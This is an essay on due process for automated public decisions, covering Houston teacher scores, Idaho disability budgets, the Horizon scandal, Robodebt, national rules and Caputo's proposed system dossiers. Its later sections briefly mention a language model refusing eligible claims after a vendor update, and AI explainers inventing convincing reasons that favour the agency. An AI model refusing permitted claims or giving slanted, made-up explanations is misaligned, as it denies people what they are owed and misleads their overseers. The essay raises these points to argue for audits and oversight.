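An explanation of an automated decision is of limited use to a person who cannot test it. Houston's school district gave teachers a general description of the private model that scored their performance, but conceded that teachers would be unable to reproduce their scores. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having much more access to the code.

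The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They knew how the laboratory worked, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The judge thought the Houston teachers also needed a way to test the result itself. He accepted that the company could keep its trade secrets, but if secrecy made a fair hearing impossible, the district had to stop using the scores to dismiss people.

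He rejected the teachers' other arguments, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On this reasoning, people can insist on checking a crude formula but cannot have it struck down just for being crude. The ruling let the claim about secrecy go to trial without deciding it. The district settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

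In Idaho, an assessor used a booklet of about 20 pages to score how well someone could perform tasks such as asking for food, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and entered the totals into the software. A difference of a few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. The department let people look at parts of the booklet but not copy them or use them at a hearing, because the publisher feared losing sales. The judge ordered the department to let people use the relevant pages on appeal, and suggested a court order to protect the rest.

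The dispute came back when the department chose a different assessment tool, whose publisher also wanted to keep its manual from recipients. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group representing the recipients, reports that a second judge found that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic". The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the department had to look for another tool. The department would have saved years by settling access to the manual before it chose the tool.

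### Who has to prove the figure?

The tenant with the £1,500 debt has to prove that she does not have a second job, although the agency holds payroll records that could show whether she does. Robodebt put people in much the same position. English criminal courts create a similar problem by presuming that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't. A 1984 statute required prosecutors to show that the computer was operating properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 and courts returned to an older presumption about mechanical devices.

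The Post Office's Horizon scandal showed the harm the presumption can do. Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for post office branches. It had no AI, and much of its work was addition and subtraction. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 branch managers in cases that involved its figures, mostly of theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that had created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions all at once.

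In theory, the presumption that a computer was working correctly is weak. A defendant only has to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But the branch managers could not easily produce that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of known errors. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in January 2025.

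A court could require whoever relies on a computer's figure to disclose the underlying data, the known faults and any recent changes, and to prove the program reliable only if those documents raise a doubt. Requiring full proof in every case would be expensive, and most calculations are right. For the housing debt, the disclosure would be a list of twelve wages and a note that the payroll data had changed format in October. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues more generally that individuals should not carry the burden of identifying and challenging unlawful systems. In a foreword to his paper, the MP Allison Gardner suggests that audits could help courts avoid another Horizon.

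### Holding off recovery

The tenant lost £750 because the deductions continued during her appeal. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003) generally prevents this. If a person can ask the authority to reconsider a decision, the authority may not enforce it until it is final. The exceptions are broad and include decisions that other laws make enforceable at once and decisions enforced early for reasons of public interest.

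Agencies object that a pause rewards people who appeal only to gain time. The cost is small for an old debt. If the housing agency waits three months to deduct £75 a month from someone who really owes it, it receives £225 later, and it can still collect the money from her allowance. A pause costs more when it applies to future payments. In Idaho, the court restored earlier budgets while the case continued. Under the settlement Courthouse News described, existing budgets stayed in place while the department designed a new tool, which the parties expected to take about two years. If some of the reductions were correct, the state has been overpaying those people for much longer than that, but it could have ended the overpayments by finishing the tool.

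### A new decision by someone who can change it

Idaho once corrected its software's budgets by having a person reconsider them. Reconsideration raised 62% of the budgets reviewed, and the department then abolished the process. Afterwards, an appeal began with an informal review by one of two managers. They could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", a phrase that nobody had defined in writing, and did not have to explain a refusal. The appeal then went to a hearing officer, who could uphold the decision or send it back but could not change the budget.

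Many recipients could not use even this process. Preparing an appeal took hours of gathering medical documents, and about 39% of recipients had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked a manager how the department ensured that people with no one to help them could appeal, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The judge ordered the department to write down what "health and safety" meant, give reasons, and obtain a commitment from a suitable representative to help each person before it confirmed a cut. These requirements go further than most discussions of automated decisions, but even a perfect explanation does not help recipients who cannot read it.

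The reviewer's attitude matters as well as her powers. Citron feared that hearing officers would assume the computer was right, so she proposed training them about automation bias and requiring them to give a detailed explanation whenever they relied on its findings. A hearing officer in the debt case would then have to write down why she believed the second job existed, and would find that her only evidence was the disputed figure.

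### Rules in Finland, Canada, the United States and Australia

Finland has the strictest of these rules. Its constitution makes officials responsible for the legality of their actions, and lawmakers worried that nobody would be responsible for a decision no official had made. A 2023 reform therefore requires officials to set the processing rules in advance and formally decide to put each automated procedure into use. Software may decide a case without an official's approval only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. Unless the decision grants what the person asked for, they must be able to request a free reconsideration, which software cannot decide.

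The claimant also learns that the decision was automated and where to find the document that authorised the procedure. However, automated decisions are exempt from the usual duty to name someone who can give more information, so the claimant may have no one to contact with questions.

The law took effect on 1 May 2023, and older systems had 18 months to comply, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma. Agencies' own accounts suggest that they follow the law. The patent and registration office, PRH, publishes its authorisation decisions. The Legal Register Centre makes a separate decision for each automated use and explains which laws apply, according to its own page, also titled *Automated decision-making*. The transport and communications agency, Traficom, says it uses no learning AI in automated decisions. These accounts don't show whether the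 decisions are correct. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, noted in a summary of the bill that it covered only fully automated, rule-based decisions. PRH accordingly doesn't count a decision as automated if software drafts it and an officer handles the case, so a hurried officer could approve drafts without the extra safeguards applying.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Departments complete a scored questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. *The Due Process Stack*, a blog post on public-sector AI, praises the Directive for treating explanation, appeals and monitoring as operational requirements instead of aspirations. The levels depend on how a department describes the harm. The housing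 agency can refund a wrong deduction, which suggests a low level, but it can't give the tenant back a flat she lost because of the missing rent. Departments publish their completed questionnaires, but the answers are their own and do not show whether appeals work.

In the United States, the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI and, where appropriate, give people timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to introduce these safeguards. There is little evidence that they have complied, because the federal inventory lists an appeal process for very few high-impact uses. The memorandum also doesn't grant rights to the public, so a claimant who never got a review would normally have to sue under another law.

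Australia's reforms after Robodebt have gone further on appeals than on automation. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 and must publish decisions with significant implications for law or policy. That should make it harder for an agency to ignore tribunal rulings, as happened with Robodebt. The government accepted, at least in principle, the Royal Commission's call for a general legal framework for automated decisions and began consulting on one in November 2024.

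| Rule | What it offers a person with a wrong debt | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's 2023 reform | Free reconsideration by a person | Statute |
| Canada's Directive | An explanation and information about how to appeal | Policy that binds federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Human review and an appeal for high-impact uses, where appropriate | Instructions to federal agencies |
| Australia's new tribunal | An independent decision, published if significant | Statute |

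### The other 1,999 tenants

Even after the tribunal cancels one tenant's debt, the program continues to count duplicate wages. If 5% of the 2,000 affected tenants appeal and 80 of those 100 win, the other 1,920 are still charged a total of £2.88 million they should not have to pay. The agency can also cancel each disputed debt just before the hearing, so that no tribunal rules on the program. Officials did this in the first Federal Court case on Robodebt.

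The test American courts use to decide how much procedure someone deserves makes the problem worse. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, a court weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard against the government's interests, including the cost. If an expert charged £30,000 to examine the housing agency's program, no court would order the examination for one tenant's £1,500 debt. Yet the same examination would correct £3 million of debts, at a cost of £15 per tenant. Citron therefore wanted courts to compare the cost of finding a software fault with the benefit to everyone the fault affects.

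An auditor can look for errors before anyone complains. If the agency raises 40,000 debts a year and 2,000 contain the payroll error, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The program adds correctly, so the auditor will notice the error only by checking the wages with employers. Auditors usually cannot cancel a debt, but they can tell the agency which error to search for. Finnish law lets an authority reopen its own mistaken decisions for up to five years without a request.

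India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, which reproduces a University of Helsinki press release, describes research by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko on the consultation that preceded Finland's law. They were concerned that digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers. An authority can reopen a case only after it learns of a mistake, and if it relies on complaints, the people harmed by the mistake have to find and report it.

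Ombudsmen can collect complaints from people who would never go to court and look for a common cause. Their recommendations are often not binding, and they depend on honest answers from the agency. The Australian ombudsman, for example, received misleading information about Robodebt. If 30 people complain that an agency has recorded second jobs they never had, the ombudsman should therefore ask for the wage data as well as the agency's explanation.

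A group action can produce a binding order that covers everyone in the group at once. In Idaho, 16 people represented all of the roughly 3,600 recipients, and their lawyers obtained evidence that no single appeal would have uncovered. The department had built its budget tool from 3,512 records, but the software could use only 733 of them, partly because many of the others contained errors. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The department had never checked how many people received too little.

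But group actions are slow and expensive. After four years, the Idaho lawyers' bill for their successful work had already reached $400,234. The department agreed in 2016 to replace the tool but missed a court deadline of June 2022. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge found the department in civil contempt, and found that it had made serious efforts but had not taken every reasonable step. A document in Idaho Legislature committee minutes (2026) is more favourable to the department and attributes the postponement to new objections from the recipients' lawyers. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had no fair replacement in November 2025, almost 14 years after the case began. In the Horizon litigation, 555 branch managers won a settlement of £57.75 million in 2019, but most of it went to lawyers and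 the investors who had funded the case.

### A dossier for every system

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring agencies to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the official record that courts examine when someone challenges the agency. This is meant to expose faulty systems without making each claimant or court investigate them from the beginning.

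It would describe what the system does, how much freedom the reviewing official has, and whether officials use that freedom. It would also cover the data, error rates for different groups, attempts to make the system fail, plans for monitoring it, and what anyone can reconstruct about a particular result. A change log would record each update and the reason for it. The agency would have to state who owns the system and who may authorise changes, and list anything the vendor refuses to disclose. In the debt case, the log would show when the agency began importing the new payroll data, and the owner would have to explain why nobody had tested for duplicates.

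Caputo also proposes that a big enough change in a model should count as a change in the rule it applies. The agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect. Suppose a vendor replaces a language model and the share of refusals on the same 1,000 test claims rises from 20% to 24%. The new model refuses 40 more claims even though the regulation is the same. An agency could commit in advance to telling the public whenever the refusal rate on its test claims changes by more than a set amount, such as two percentage points.

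Courts would then apply what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If the agency had kept a proper dossier and independent auditors had confirmed that it met the standards, judges would presume the technical side of its decision reasonable. A claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw. The court could then order the agency to reconsider only the cases the flaw affected, rather than cancel every decision the system had made, which could leave millions of people without a settled decision. Caputo accepts, though, that a system that regularly refuses eligible people may need a complete reversal.

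### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Caputo argues more broadly that AI could make government more open than it was when only people ran it. He defines "scrutability" as how easily outsiders can understand a decision's reasons and identify who is responsible for it. Governments have tended to become less scrutable as they became more capable, because experts and their procedures are hard for anyone else to follow. A language model could reverse this by making long records easy to search. A tenant could ask which wages produced her debt and what evidence would help her appeal. A parliamentary researcher could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on. An AI auditor could check all 40,000 debts instead of 100.

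This is plausible for facts already in the record. The AI auditor would be much less useful if it read the same duplicated payroll data as the program, since it would also find a second job. To catch the error, it would need the employers' own records, or instructions to look for suspicious patterns. The agency would also control the system that explains its decisions to the tenant. Caputo warns that an agency could use such a system to favour its own position, and that a language model can invent a convincing reason. He recommends that explanations cite specific evidence and that someone check it against the record.

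One obvious objection is that the dossier adds paperwork. Caputo's own example of excessive procedure is an American air quality standard that took three years to revise by a single number and came with a 200-page preamble. He replies that one dossier can serve every case a system handles, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the number of cases. A dossier that costs £200,000 a year to maintain would add £5 to each of 40,000 debts, but £500 to each decision at a small council that makes 400 a year with its own system. Caputo would let agencies write less about low-stakes systems, but small councils can make high-stakes decisions too, so those that use the same product should be able to share a dossier. He accepts that his proposal fails if audits become as complicated as the systems they examine.

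Correcting the payroll error would alter 2,000 debts, which might well count as a major change that requires notice. Delaying the correction to give notice could hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. The agency should be able to stop the wrong deductions first and publish its explanation afterwards.

Deference to audits could also lead agencies to treat them as a formality, because completing one would earn a court's trust even if the auditors had asked the wrong questions. Idaho's department defended its budget tool by arguing that the sample behind it was statistically significant, and a weak auditor might have accepted that. The judge instead asked how many people had received too little money, and the department did not know. Courts could require every dossier to include an answer to that question, based on a random sample of real cases that someone independent of the agency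 has recalculated from the original documents, which for the housing agency would mean phoning employers.
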